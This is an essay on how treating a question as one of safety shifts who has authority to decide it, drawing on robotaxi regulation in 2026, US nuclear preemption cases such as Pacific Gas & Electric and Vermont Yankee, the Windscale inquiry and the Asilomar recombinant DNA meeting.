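# How treating a question as one of safety changes who has authority over it

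## What it means to treat a question as one of safety

A *safety frame* treats an issue mainly as a matter of preventing accidents, injury or catastrophe. Over the last eighty years governments have applied this frame to nuclear reactors, genetic engineering, parts of the internet and, more recently, artificial intelligence. They have good reasons to, since dangers such as reactor meltdowns need planning in advance. But once officials treat a question as one of safety, people who know how to estimate and contain hazards have a claim to decide it that other people lack. Profit, ownership and the kind of life people want may then drop out of the decision, even though nobody has argued that they don't matter.

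### Two descriptions of a driverless taxi

In September 2026 the Minneapolis city council took up an ordinance on driverless taxis, which Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs in several American cities. The ordinance would require a human "safety monitor" in every car. The monitor would be a paid, licensed driver, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026), and would earn at least the minimum wage, according to Rogelberg's *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles...* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, thought the ordinance was meant both to reduce hazards and to protect drivers' jobs, and that protecting jobs was the bigger motive.

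A driverless taxi can be accurately described both as a hazard and as a change in who owns and earns what, and the two descriptions call for different experts. Driverless taxis have got in the way of first responders during emergencies, a problem that Trevellyan (2026), in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, described as one that had made headlines for months. A council worried about this needs fire chiefs, software engineers and people who can read crash statistics. But driverless taxis also change who gets the fare. Part of it used to go to a driver who probably lived nearby, and now it goes to the company that owns the fleet. On that question the useful witnesses are drivers, union officials and labor economists, and an expert on braking distances has nothing special to contribute.

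A bill in Congress shows how the choice between them can affect who has authority. Under the SELF DRIVE Act, a manufacturer would prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that its vehicle is safe enough to drive itself. If the safety case met the Act's requirements, states and cities could not restrict the vehicle, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. This is *pre-emption*, the rule that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. A city could not then keep robotaxis out to protect its drivers' incomes, even though the safety case would not address incomes. A House committee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, and Smart Cities Dive reported that one of its two sponsors, Debbie Dingell, had withdrawn her support and voted no.

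### What a frame can change

Four parts of a decision are at stake, and it helps to have separate words for them.

- The *agenda* is the set of questions a decision process sets out to answer. "How often do these cars crash?" may be on it while "who should own them?" is not.
- *Participation* covers the people whom the process invites, hears or gives a vote.
- The *grounds* are the kinds of reason that can change the decision, by law or by custom. A regulator may listen politely to a reason that it has no power to act on.
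- The *venue* is the institution that decides, such as a regulator, a court, a legislature, a city council or an expert committee.

A frame can change any one of these without changing the others. Suppose a city holds an open hearing on robotaxis, but state law lets the council restrict them only on evidence about crashes. Every taxi driver in town can speak about lost income, but nothing they say about it can lawfully change the vote. Participation has grown even though the grounds for the decision have narrowed. The reverse also happens, since three officials meeting in private may be free to weigh anything they like, including jobs. The number of people who take part therefore doesn't show which grounds the decision can rest on.

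A dispute can be entirely about who has the authority to decide. According to ABC 10 News' *San Diego City councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026), two San Diego councilmembers urged local and state officials to restore local control over what drives on city streets. Such a demand is about who should judge the cars, so two people can agree on it while disagreeing about how dangerous the cars are.

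Two kinds of question tend to be handled badly when an issue is treated as one of safety. A *distributive question* asks who gains, who pays, who owns and who bears the risk. With robotaxis, one example is who should get the share of the fare that used to go to the driver. A *cultural question* concerns meaning, identity, ways of life and what kind of future people want. An example might be whether a person stepping off a curb ought to be able to look a driver in the eye, and whether a town wants to give that up even if the machine brakes sooner. The political theorist Langdon Winner and the sociologist Brian Wynne both complained that the language of risk pushes such questions aside. Both kinds are substantive and can be answered. Legislatures settle distributive questions every time they write a tax law, but a better estimate of the crash rate won't answer either kind.

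### Five accounts of who gets authority

Each of the theories that follow explains part of how describing a problem can give someone power over it, though none is a theory of safety as such.

In *The Culture of Public Problems*, a 1981 study of drinking and driving, the sociologist Gusfield asked how a condition becomes a particular sort of public problem. Part of the answer is *ownership*, which means that some groups have the standing to define a problem and others defer to them. The book also separates causal responsibility (what produces the harm) from political responsibility (who has a duty to do something about it). A fatal crash at night can have many causes, including an unlit bend, a car that crumples badly and a bar that no bus serves. Yet according to Gusfield, research and policy settled on the "killer drunk". A later review of the book, *Making visible the politics and ethics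 of alcohol policy research*, calls the result a "drama of individualism", in which the fault lies with the motorist's morals and not with institutions or the physical environment. Gusfield thought that this picture came from political and ethical choices and was not dictated by the facts. Even when drinking and driving is treated as a question of safety, then, there is still a choice between blaming the drinker, which makes the problem one for the police and the courts, and blaming the missing bus, which makes it one for transport planners.

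Those who own a problem usually have rivals. In *The System of Professions* (1988), Abbott described professions as competing for *jurisdiction*, the recognized right to handle a type of problem. For Abbott, professional work consists of classifying a case (diagnosis), reasoning about it (inference) and acting on it (treatment). A profession presses its claim before an audience, such as the courts or the public, and the resulting settlement may give one side full control or divide the work. A typical case is the struggle between social workers and psychiatrists, to which Abbott gave a lot of attention, according to *The professions as an object of study* (2008). A person in distress can be seen as a patient with an illness or a client with bad housing, and the diagnosis largely determines which profession handles the case. A later review of *The System of Professions* adds that professions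 compete for jurisdiction over *solvable* problems, which matters for safety. A profession can turn "Is this car safe enough?" into a problem it knows how to solve, but no profession has persuaded anyone that it can do the same with "Should people still drive for a living?"

A group can also win by showing that its rival isn't doing science. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) gave the name *boundary-work* to the way scientists pick out certain features of science to separate it from something else. They do it to expand into territory that others claim, to shut out competitors as amateurs or frauds, and to protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for bad consequences. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe, who read character from the shape of the skull, told audiences to check his claims for themselves. His opponents replied that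 only people with the right training could judge. Combe lost the argument, which was as much about who could take part as about skulls.

Gieryn's example from 1982 is closer to the present subject. The Reagan administration feared that Soviet weapons makers were learning from American research, and the Defense Department had just blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at one engineering meeting. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences answered that university science was basic knowledge, distinct from military know-how, and should be free of controls. It also reminded legislators that basic science was essential to technological progress, and hinted that science deserved more money. The panel thus separated science from technology when arguing against controls, but linked them when seeking funds. Gieryn did not accuse the panel of bad faith, since science is both pure and applied and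 the panel could choose which side to emphasize.

The legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff applied the idea to regulation. An agency that limits a chemical needs scientific support, but its opponents will publicly pick that support apart until the gaps show. The agency must then rebuild a plausible scientific rationale, or its decision loses legitimacy. *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (Jasanoff, 1987) describes this cycle and the disputes it sets off over where science stops and policy starts. A typical dispute is whether tumors in mice should count as evidence of danger to people. Classifying that question as science sends it to a panel of toxicologists, while classifying it as policy means an elected official can answer for it. Critics accuse agencies both of using bad science and of bending science to politics, and the conventional remedy for both, as Jasanoff noted elsewhere,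 is to bring in more independent scientists. Doing so already takes a position on where science stops and policy starts.

Political scientists describe a similar process but focus on institutions. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in a 1993 book on American policymaking, argued that most policies stay the same for years and then change abruptly. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) explains how this happens. A *policy image* is the way people understand and discuss an issue. A *policy monopoly* exists when a small set of groups and officials keeps one image dominant and controls access to the institution that decides. Calling the issue dull or technical helps them, because outsiders lose interest or lack the expertise to take part. Excluded groups respond by *venue shopping*, which means taking the issue to a court, a legislative committee or the general public, where a different image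 may gain support. If it does, new participants get involved, attention rises, and the monopoly can collapse, as Baumgartner and Jones found in nuclear power and other fields.

Their theory allows for safety either to close a debate to outsiders or to open it to them. Safety can have a humdrum image, as a matter of valve tolerances and inspection schedules that interests nobody outside the trade. It can also have an alarming one, and alarm is about the best way to draw outsiders in. Cases where the safety frame did not shrink participation are therefore easy to find.

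*Securitization* goes further and treats a danger as an emergency. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarizes. An issue is non-political when governments leave it alone, political when it goes through public debate and ordinary procedure, and securitized when leaders present it as a threat to survival and claim the right to exceptional measures. The claim is a *speech act*, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. Wæver's earlier essay, *Securitization and Desecuritization*, stresses that by naming a security problem the state claims a special right to use whatever means it needs, and that something becomes a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". The 1998 book added that leaders can only make a securitizing *move*, which succeeds if a relevant audience accepts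 it.

Ordinary safety policy usually works within the law, whereas securitizing an issue means seeking permission to step outside it. Road deaths far outnumber deaths from terrorism every year, yet governments handle them with seat-belt laws and speed limits, while they have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war. Scholars have extended securitization theory well beyond armies and borders, for instance to computer networks. Some critics object to the theory's bias against emergency politics and want climate change securitized so that governments finally put enough resources into addressing it.

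Nobody has a good test for when securitization has happened, which is a weakness of the theory. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of the research, reports that scholars have found the original criteria for an audience's acceptance vague, and that there is often more than one audience. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win over British public opinion but did get Parliament's formal agreement. The move succeeded in one sense, because the troops went, but a theory built on persuasion should better account for the public's opposition.

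### Why the effect is hard to prove

Claims about safety frames face much the same difficulty. Suppose a regulator hears only from engineers and nobody asks who will profit. The safety frame may be the reason, but the industry may be strong enough to keep that question out however the issue is described, the important facts may be secret, or the officials may have had three weeks to act. These causes also often occur together. *Policy Competition and Friction*, a study of how institutions compete for control of policy, lists professional prestige, technically sophisticated or classified subject matter, and institutional development among the things that give a policy regime autonomy, and one regime can easily have them all.

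The rival explanations make somewhat different predictions. If industry power shuts out the taxi drivers' complaint about income, the complaint should fail wherever they take it. If secrecy is to blame, opening the files should help. If haste is to blame, the question should come back once the deadline has passed. If the framing is the cause, the same complaint from the same people should get a hearing where officials treat robotaxis as a labor matter, but not where they treat them as a vehicle-safety matter.

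Framing a question as one of safety may be partly an effect of who has authority over it, because people choose arguments that the authority can act on. Drivers' unions do this openly. *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reports that in Cambridge, Massachusetts, they and other groups warned the Transportation Committee of both economic and safety risks. The Teamsters told a Senate subcommittee that unregulated autonomous vehicles would harm both road safety and the millions of jobs connected to commercial driving. In its *Statement for the Record* (2026), the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a federation of transport unions, argued that its members' own safety depends on vehicles behaving predictably. The danger to a road crew may be real, and a vehicle-safety regulator can act on it, but that regulator can't act on lost wages. A company that would rather not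 discuss wages also has a motive to prefer a safety rule.

A good case therefore compares the same issue under two frames. Robotaxis come close, because in 2026 the same cars faced a city ordinance that included a wage provision and a federal bill built around a safety case. But a city council and Congress differ in many other ways, including who lobbies them and whose votes they need. Local politics complicated the council's decision too, since the mayor had criticized the ordinance and could veto it, as MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) noted on the morning of the final vote. A cleaner comparison would hold the technology, the companies and the country fixed, and examine what happens when the law assigns the hazards to one body and the costs to another.

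## Nuclear power from 1946: federal control of safety, state control of cost

Since 1954, federal officials in the United States have decided whether a nuclear reactor is safe enough, while state officials have decided whether their state needs the electricity and can afford it. Both deal with the same reactor, the same company and the same opponents, but they can consider different arguments. Opponents have to argue about safety before the federal regulator, but they are better off raising other objections, such as cost, before a state legislature.

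### One commission with two jobs

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress made nuclear technology a government monopoly controlled by a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. Heflin (2023), in *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power*, attributes the monopoly mainly to worry about military uses. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then let private companies own and run reactors under a federal license. The commission now had to help create an industry and judge whether its reactors were safe enough to license.

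Promotion seems to have come more naturally to the Atomic Energy Commission. *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock 1983) describes how the commission and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pushed hard for civilian uses while electric companies worried about the cost. Scientists largely wrote the regulatory laws, and few other people understood what the commission did. This arrangement closely fits what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly.

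Congress kept the distributive questions that arose in those years away from the people who licensed reactors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what a reactor's owner would have to pay after an accident, which settled in advance who would bear part of the loss. States continued to regulate electricity prices. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), a case about California's refusal to approve new reactors, recounts a 1954 exchange on the House floor. One representative asked whether the commission would have to decide if the public needed a given reactor. Another answered that federal and state authorities already regulated that, and that the bill did not touch it. In 1959 Congress let states take over regulation of some lesser radioactive materials by agreement, but kept reactors and dangerous waste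 under the commission. It also left states free to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards", and lawyers have argued over that phrase ever since.

In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. Safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and promotion went to an energy research agency whose work the Department of Energy later absorbed. Congress wanted to keep the promotion of reactors from compromising judgments about their safety, and the split gave the regulator one job instead of two. Federal licensing still depended on safety, and in 1982 the regulator repealed its rules on whether a utility had the money to build and run a plant. A utility's finances were relevant to the regulator only if they affected public health and safety.

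### Safety as a way in

Federal licensing was open to outsiders, up to a point. The law entitles any person "whose interest may be affected" to ask for a hearing. The hearing board, however, can act only on objections within the commission's remit. Suppose a dairy farmer doesn't want an electric company to become the biggest landowner in the county, or just doesn't want the valley to turn into an industrial site. A safety board can do nothing with either complaint, but it can do something about a pipe that might crack, so the farmer goes and finds an engineer. (After a federal court ruling in 1971 the boards also had to consider environmental effects, which lengthened the list of usable objections.)

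The dispute over emergency cooling shows how much opponents could achieve this way. If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, the fuel keeps producing heat even after the chain reaction stops, so an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho, the emergency water failed to reach a simulated core. The commission issued interim rules in 1971. Opponents attacked them in one licensing hearing after another, and in January 1972 the commission moved the dispute to a single national hearing. It ran into 1973, with about 125 days of sessions and more than 20,000 pages of transcript.

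Some sixty citizens' groups joined forces for the hearing, with a technical case from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT. Their most damaging witnesses were the government's own reactor researchers, several of whom testified that they doubted the calculations behind the rules. At the end of 1973 the commission tightened the rules. Among other changes, it lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The tighter rules improved safety, but few people join a citizens' group over such a technical change, and the question of whether the country should build hundreds of reactors had never been on the agenda.

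The hearings, however, had effects outside the hearing room. Baumgartner and Jones counted magazine articles about nuclear power, sorted them by whether their titles were good or bad news for the industry, and compared the results with counts of congressional hearings. In the 1950s, attention was enthusiastic. When attention rose again from the late 1960s, the tone turned hostile, years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Disagreement among experts also gave critics an opening in licensing, and the issue then spread to the courts, more committees of Congress, the states and eventually investors. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

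This sequence fits the idea that an argument about safety broke the monopoly, but doesn't prove it. Construction costs were rising in the same years, and demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973, so investors had reason to be nervous even without the Union of Concerned Scientists.

Even objections based on health could fail if the harm was psychological. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island wrecked one reactor while its twin was shut down for refueling. When the owner wanted to restart the undamaged reactor, a residents' group argued that the regulator must first consider the severe psychological harm that a restart could do to people nearby. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* on April 19, 1983. Tarlock reports that the justices read the federal law on environmental review as covering direct effects on the physical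 environment, which excluded the residents' distress. The residents had kept to the subject of safety more closely than most objectors do, but they feared an accident, and under this reading a board that thinks an accident very unlikely has no duty to consider how that fear affects people living near the plant.

### California finds an economic reason

The Court decided the California case the next day. It concerned spent fuel, the used uranium from a reactor, which stays intensely radioactive. The industry had expected to reprocess this fuel, so companies built cooling pools for short-term storage, but by the early 1980s about 8,000 metric tons had accumulated. California could make a safety argument, because leaking fuel is dangerous, or an economic one, because a reactor has to shut down if its pool fills up, which is expensive.

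In 1976 California's legislature barred new reactors until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a working method for permanently disposing of nuclear waste. It passed the law as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot initiative that would also have stopped new plants until there was a disposal method. The stated reason for Proposition 15 was the threat of harm to the state's land and people. The legislative committee behind the moratorium called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". Voters rejected the initiative, the legislature's version took effect, and two utilities sued, arguing that the federal Atomic Energy Act pre-empted the state law.

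Judging from the transcript of oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Pacific Gas and Electric Company v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission* (1983), the two sides agreed on a surprising amount. The utilities' lawyer conceded that a state could reject a nuclear plant because it didn't need more power or because the plant cost too much, if it treated coal and hydroelectric plants the same way. The federal government's lawyer, who supported the utilities, said there would be no objection to a state banning reactors because their electricity was too expensive. Both lawyers denied that California had acted on such economic grounds.

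Laurence Tribe, for California, insisted that it had. The Chief Justice asked him whether the worst that could happen was that investors would be left with a lot of ghost plants. Tribe answered that the ghosts would haunt the people of California, because utility commissions let companies recover such losses through higher rates. This argument is about who pays when a reactor closes, and Tribe could make it openly because the law treated cost as a state matter.

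Justice White, writing for the Court, took the case in steps.

1. He first asked whether California was trying to tell anyone how to build or run a reactor. A state may not do that for any reason, economic reasons included, because Congress gave the job to the federal regulator alone. California's law did nothing of the kind.
2. White then rejected the state's boldest argument, that it could ban new plants until the federal government satisfied its safety concerns. The federal government had occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, apart from a few powers that Congress had expressly handed to the states. A ban that rested on safety would fail even if it contradicted no particular federal rule.
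3. The law therefore needed some other reason, and White accepted the one California gave. Without a disposal method, costs could rise unpredictably and reactors might have to close. The utilities objected that the law set no limit on cost and that companion provisions spoke of public health. White declined to go looking for the state's "true motive". Legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, he wrote, and California could have stopped the plants one at a time on economic grounds anyway.
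4. Federal regulators had decided to keep licensing reactors while the waste problem remained open. White saw no conflict, since they had decided only that it was safe to go ahead, and a state could still think it a bad investment.
5. The ban did get in the way of Congress's wish to promote nuclear power. But Congress had not wanted promotion "at all costs", and it had left the states enough authority to slow or stop nuclear power for economic reasons.

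All nine justices agreed on the result. The moratorium and Proposition 15 were nearly the same ban, proposed for different reasons. Under White's reasoning, the moratorium survived because its purpose was economic, and it would have been struck down if its purpose had been safety. The two measures also differed in who would judge safety. On the appeals court's reading, Proposition 15 would have made California decide for itself whether a disposal method was safe, while the legislature left that judgment to the federal government. No court had to rule on Proposition 15, because it never became law.

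Tarlock thought there was no real difference between an economic and a safety regulation of nuclear waste, and that the Court had simply shown the people who draft state laws how to write them so that they would be upheld. Tribe had outlined this approach in a law review article four years earlier. One justice asked him whether a total ban would survive if the only motive was that people thought reactors unsafe. Tribe said he believed it would, but was glad he didn't have to defend that view.

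Justices Blackmun and Stevens agreed with the result but not with White's remarks on safety. Blackmun pointed out that the federal regulator judges the dangers of nuclear power without weighing them against the costs and risks of other ways to make electricity. States do make that comparison, but White's rule would require them to ignore the risks of reactors when making it. Blackmun warned, quoting a law professor, that the decision on "broad grounds" would then fall to the utility that wanted to build. There might be no public body to decide whether a reactor was worth its combined cost and danger.

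### The case for a single safety regulator

Still, there are good reasons for a single agency to judge safety. In another nuclear case in 1984, the Supreme Court explained that Congress believed the federal commission was better qualified than the states to set standards in so complex a field. If one state required a thicker wall and another required a different pump, manufacturers would end up building many slightly different reactors, and nobody would gain much experience with any of them. Fallout also crosses state lines, so a state with lax standards would put people in neighboring states at risk.

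A strict state can also burden its neighbors if it refuses reactors as too dangerous but still buys nuclear electricity from next door, leaving another state with the hazard and the waste. The Second Circuit's *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2013) records that in 2011 Vermont let its utilities buy power from a reactor in New Hampshire while the state was trying to close its own.

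### Vermont looks for another word

The Vermont Yankee reactor supplied about a third of Vermont's electricity, and its federal license ran until March 21, 2012. State laws passed in 2005 and 2006 barred the plant from running or storing new waste after that date unless the legislature approved. If the legislature did nothing, the plant would close, and no court could review the inaction. The 2006 law listed reasonable considerations for the legislature, such as the need for power and the cost of the alternatives. The federal regulator renewed the license for twenty years, a bill to keep the plant open failed in the state senate, and Entergy, the plant's owner, sued.

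In 1983, White declined to look for a motive, but the Vermont judges did. The trial judge went through many hours of recordings of debates and committee meetings, and the appeals court relied on them. One committee chair, on learning that the state could not regulate for radiological safety, replied, "Okay, let's find another word for safety." Another legislator said, "we carefully don't use that word here". When the chair steered a member of the state's nuclear advisory panel toward purely economic risks, the panel member said that "a safety problem has economic implications, too".

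The hearings on the 2005 law had gone much the same way. When one representative mentioned radiological safety, another corrected him or her, saying, "It can only be about economics and aesthetics." A state official suggested treating the value of keeping the plant as an "aesthetic issue". Another representative later praised the committee because its findings had been "emasculated and sanitized". During work on a third law, about inspecting the plant, an official handed out a sheet called "Everything You Wanted to Ask About Preemption But Shouldn't".

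Aesthetics were a lawful ground for the decision, so a cultural question, unusually, had official standing. The legislators cited aesthetics to hide their concern about radiation.

When Vermont's Public Service Board considered storing more waste at the plant, most of those who came to its public meetings opposed the idea. They worried about natural and man-made disasters, the quality of the storage technology, and harm to the environment. The board could act on a great many things, but not on radiation. This was the reverse of the problem facing taxi drivers, who may talk about wages to officials who can act only on crashes. In 2006 the board approved the storage and gave its economic benefit as the most significant factor, including about $61 million that customers would save between 2008 and 2012.

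The Second Circuit struck down the 2006 law and the disputed parts of the 2005 one, partly because of legislators' recorded remarks about safety and partly because Vermont's economic case was weaker than California's had been. In California in 1983, customers bought electricity from a local monopoly, and the cost of a shutdown would go directly onto their bills. Vermont Yankee sold its power on an open wholesale market, and the state's utilities could already buy from cheaper or greener plants, so closing the reactor would not have given them any new choices. A state with a stronger economic case might have kept its laws despite similar remarks.

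Judge Carney agreed with the outcome only because the Supreme Court's words in 1983 seemed to require it. She distinguished a state that dictates what kind of backup generator a plant must install, which Congress surely meant to forbid, from a state that decides at the end of a plant's license that it no longer wants the plant. The case for one national regulator is much stronger against the first kind of law. Carney also thought that a rule based on motive gives states an irresistible incentive to hide their safety concerns, and the Vermont transcripts strongly support her view.

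The majority advised Vermont to take its worries to the federal regulator and ask for a hearing, so the state could still speak about safety, but only as a petitioner. Within two weeks of the ruling, Entergy announced that it would close the plant anyway, because cheap natural gas had driven down the price of electricity. The reactor shut down permanently in December 2014.

### Whether motive should count

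The Supreme Court could have settled the matter in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) but did not. Virginia had banned uranium mining soon after the country's largest known deposit was discovered there. Federal law covers the milling of uranium ore and the storage of the resulting waste, but not the mining. The deposit's owners argued that the mining ban was a pretext and that Virginia's real concern was radiation from the milling.

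Virginia won, but Heflin describes a Court split into three groups of three justices. Justice Gorsuch's group thought it enough that the federal law did not cover mining, and doubted that judges should investigate legislators' motives at all. Justice Ginsburg's group agreed about mining but refused to join the criticism of inquiries into motive. Chief Justice Roberts's group dissented and would have examined the ban's purpose. No opinion had a majority, so the 1983 decision still governs. If Gorsuch's approach ever prevails, a state could restrict a federally regulated hazard by banning a related activity that federal law does not cover, and courts would not examine evidence of the legislators' motives.

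States have meanwhile found ways to block nuclear plants without stating a reason. By 2023, according to Heflin, Hawaii required a two-thirds vote in each house of its legislature before a nuclear plant could be built, and Maine required a statewide vote. Nobody records voters' reasons, so others can only guess at them. In 2015 the European Union tried to avoid the same guessing over genetically modified crops by letting governments ban growing them for listed reasons other than safety.

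### A hundred days at Windscale

In 1977 Britain held a single inquiry with a broad agenda, instead of dividing the questions between two governments as the United States did. British Nuclear Fuels, a state-owned company, wanted to build a plant at Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast, to reprocess used fuel from British and foreign reactors. Roger Parker, a High Court judge, heard evidence for a hundred days on whether Britain should reprocess this fuel at all, as well as whether the plant would be safe. Objectors could argue about the spread of nuclear weapons, civil liberties and the need for the plant, most of which an American licensing board would have ruled out of order. Parker recommended approval, and Parliament agreed in 1978.

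In *Rationality and Ritual*, his 1982 study of the inquiry, Brian Wynne criticized Parker, the judge, for treating the dispute as though it had a factual answer that an impartial person could find by testing the evidence. Some objectors distrusted the nuclear industry as an institution, or did not want a society that depended on plutonium. Parker split their position into separate claims about radiation doses and demand for electricity, and ruled on them one by one. In the terms used for the robotaxis, participation and the agenda were both wide, but the grounds were narrow.

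Wynne had taken part on the objectors' side, which may have biased his account. The result may also have a commercial explanation, since reprocessing Japanese fuel promised to earn a lot of money and ministers might have wanted the plant whatever the judge's reasoning. Still, Wynne's account suggests that people who are allowed to raise a question will not necessarily get an answer to it.

### Cutting back the safety regulator, 2025 to 2026

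Recent debate in the United States has been about whether the safety regulator has too much say. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. On May 23, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the commission to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security as well as safety, and to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months. The commission was also to reconsider its working assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, carries some risk. The order called for staff cuts, shorter public hearings, and final versions of the revised rules by November 2026. A companion order created a way for the Department of Energy to approve test reactors without a commission license. In June 2025 the president dismissed a commissioner.

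The reformers have a point, because people blame a regulator for accidents but hardly ever for reactors that nobody built. A regulator responsible only for safety will therefore tend to be too careful. If coal plants supply the power instead, their smoke also causes deaths, which licensing boards don't have to count.

The order gives safety somewhat less weight, but it does little to bring back the questions that safety had crowded out. Benefits to the economy and national security are totals for the whole country, and they don't settle who pays for a plant or who lives beside it. The authority that the commission loses goes mostly to the president, the Department of Energy, and companies that can now hold regulators to a deadline. The order also partly reverses the 1974 separation of regulation from promotion, since it directs the safety regulator to consider the promoter's goals again.

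States gain very little, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1983 that the federal government occupies the whole field of nuclear safety. A state therefore can't set stricter safety rules of its own when the federal rules get looser. Local opponents probably lose the most, because a licensing hearing is the one place where the law provides for them to raise safety concerns, and the order is meant to make it shorter. State officials can still refuse a new plant as unnecessary or too expensive. If their real concern is the looser federal standard, they have the same reason Vermont's legislators had to present a safety concern as something else.

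## Genetic engineering in the laboratory, 1971 to 1982: an expert meeting and a citizens' board

Congress and the courts decided which objections counted in the nuclear disputes, but in genetic engineering scientists made the first choice themselves. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people met on the California coast to decide how the work could safely start again. The next year a panel of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up much the same question and considered nearly the same things, although its members were very different from the people who had met in California.

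### A postponed experiment

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. In the early 1970s biologists began to use enzymes that cut DNA at precise points and leave "sticky" ends, so that a piece from a toad will attach to a piece from a bacterium. The researcher puts the combined DNA into a microbe, usually the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copies the foreign DNA each time it divides. Some scientists feared that a harmless microbe might acquire a gene for a toxin, for resistance to antibiotics or for tumors, and then be carried out of the laboratory in someone's gut. Nobody knew how likely this was. Escaped bacteria could multiply, unlike a spilled chemical, which gets weaker as it spreads. The biologist Sydney Brenner warned that in this field "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious" (quoted in Cobb, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly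 Will*, 2025).

The argument began over one experiment. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to find out whether SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, could carry foreign genes into animal cells. His group also planned to put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*. In June 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop on Long Island, and a microbiologist there, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg asked other scientists what they thought, and that fall he postponed the part that involved *E. coli*, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. (Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, the main federal funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981, so his own agency is a large part of the story he tells.)

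In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar, a conference center in Pacific Grove, to discuss tumor viruses. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the dead could easily be people who had nothing to do with the experiments and no share in the fame. Watson was raising a distributive question, about who bears the risk and who gets the credit, and it arose naturally from a discussion of laboratory safety.

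That summer, at another scientific meeting, Herbert Boyer described how an enzyme could splice DNA of different origins. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. He and six colleagues met for one day in April 1974. In July they published a request that scientists everywhere defer two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and those that would link DNA from animal viruses to other viral or bacterial DNA. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting of "involved scientists". As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause.

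### The guest list

The phrase "involved scientists" largely determined who came to the second and much more famous Asilomar meeting, held from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg took suggestions but decided the final list. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues gave three ways to qualify: being chosen by the chairs of the scientific sessions, doing or considering recombinant DNA research, or being an expert with special insight into the hazards. The organizers counted 155 participants, 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Researchers from Merck, General Electric and other companies attended, but no organization had an official delegate. The committee said it had limited attendance to keep the discussion frank.

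Journalists attended on the condition that they file nothing until the meeting ended. They could record the sessions to help them write their stories but could not broadcast the tapes.

The National Academy of Sciences' program for the Asilomar meeting, *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), set aside Wednesday evening and one slot after lunch on Monday for law and public policy. Roger Dworkin, one of four lawyers at the meeting, estimates in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978) that scientists outnumbered policy experts by about thirty-five to one. He reports that when a participant raised a policy question during the scientific sessions, the chair ignored it or ruled it out of order and reminded the questioner that Wednesday night was the time for that. The only policy point that speakers often repeated, he writes, was the importance of avoiding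 outside control.

On Wednesday morning participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People. Its signatories, who included biologists at Harvard and MIT, did not believe molecular biologists could regulate this work wisely on their own. They wanted the pause to continue until the public had a real part in the decision. The meeting never formally discussed the letter. The organizers weren't wholly responsible for the critics' absence, since Berg had invited one signatory, Jonathan Beckwith, who did not attend. Dworkin thought staying away was the critics' only practical course, because if they had come and lost, the result would have looked like a consensus that included them.

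Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, later suggested that the organizers could have drawn up the list differently, by asking health organizations for nominations, putting out an open call for papers, or approaching environmental groups and people concerned with workers' health. Fredrickson notes that Krimsky also admitted that the organizers might then have lost control of the issues.

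### Which scientists understood the hazard

Most of these extra guests would also have come to talk about safety, and even the scientists in the room disagreed about it. On Tuesday a working group presented a long report that sorted experiments into classes and set precautions for each. Ephraim Anderson, of Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection. He asked the panel members to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemic disease. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had probably had too little.

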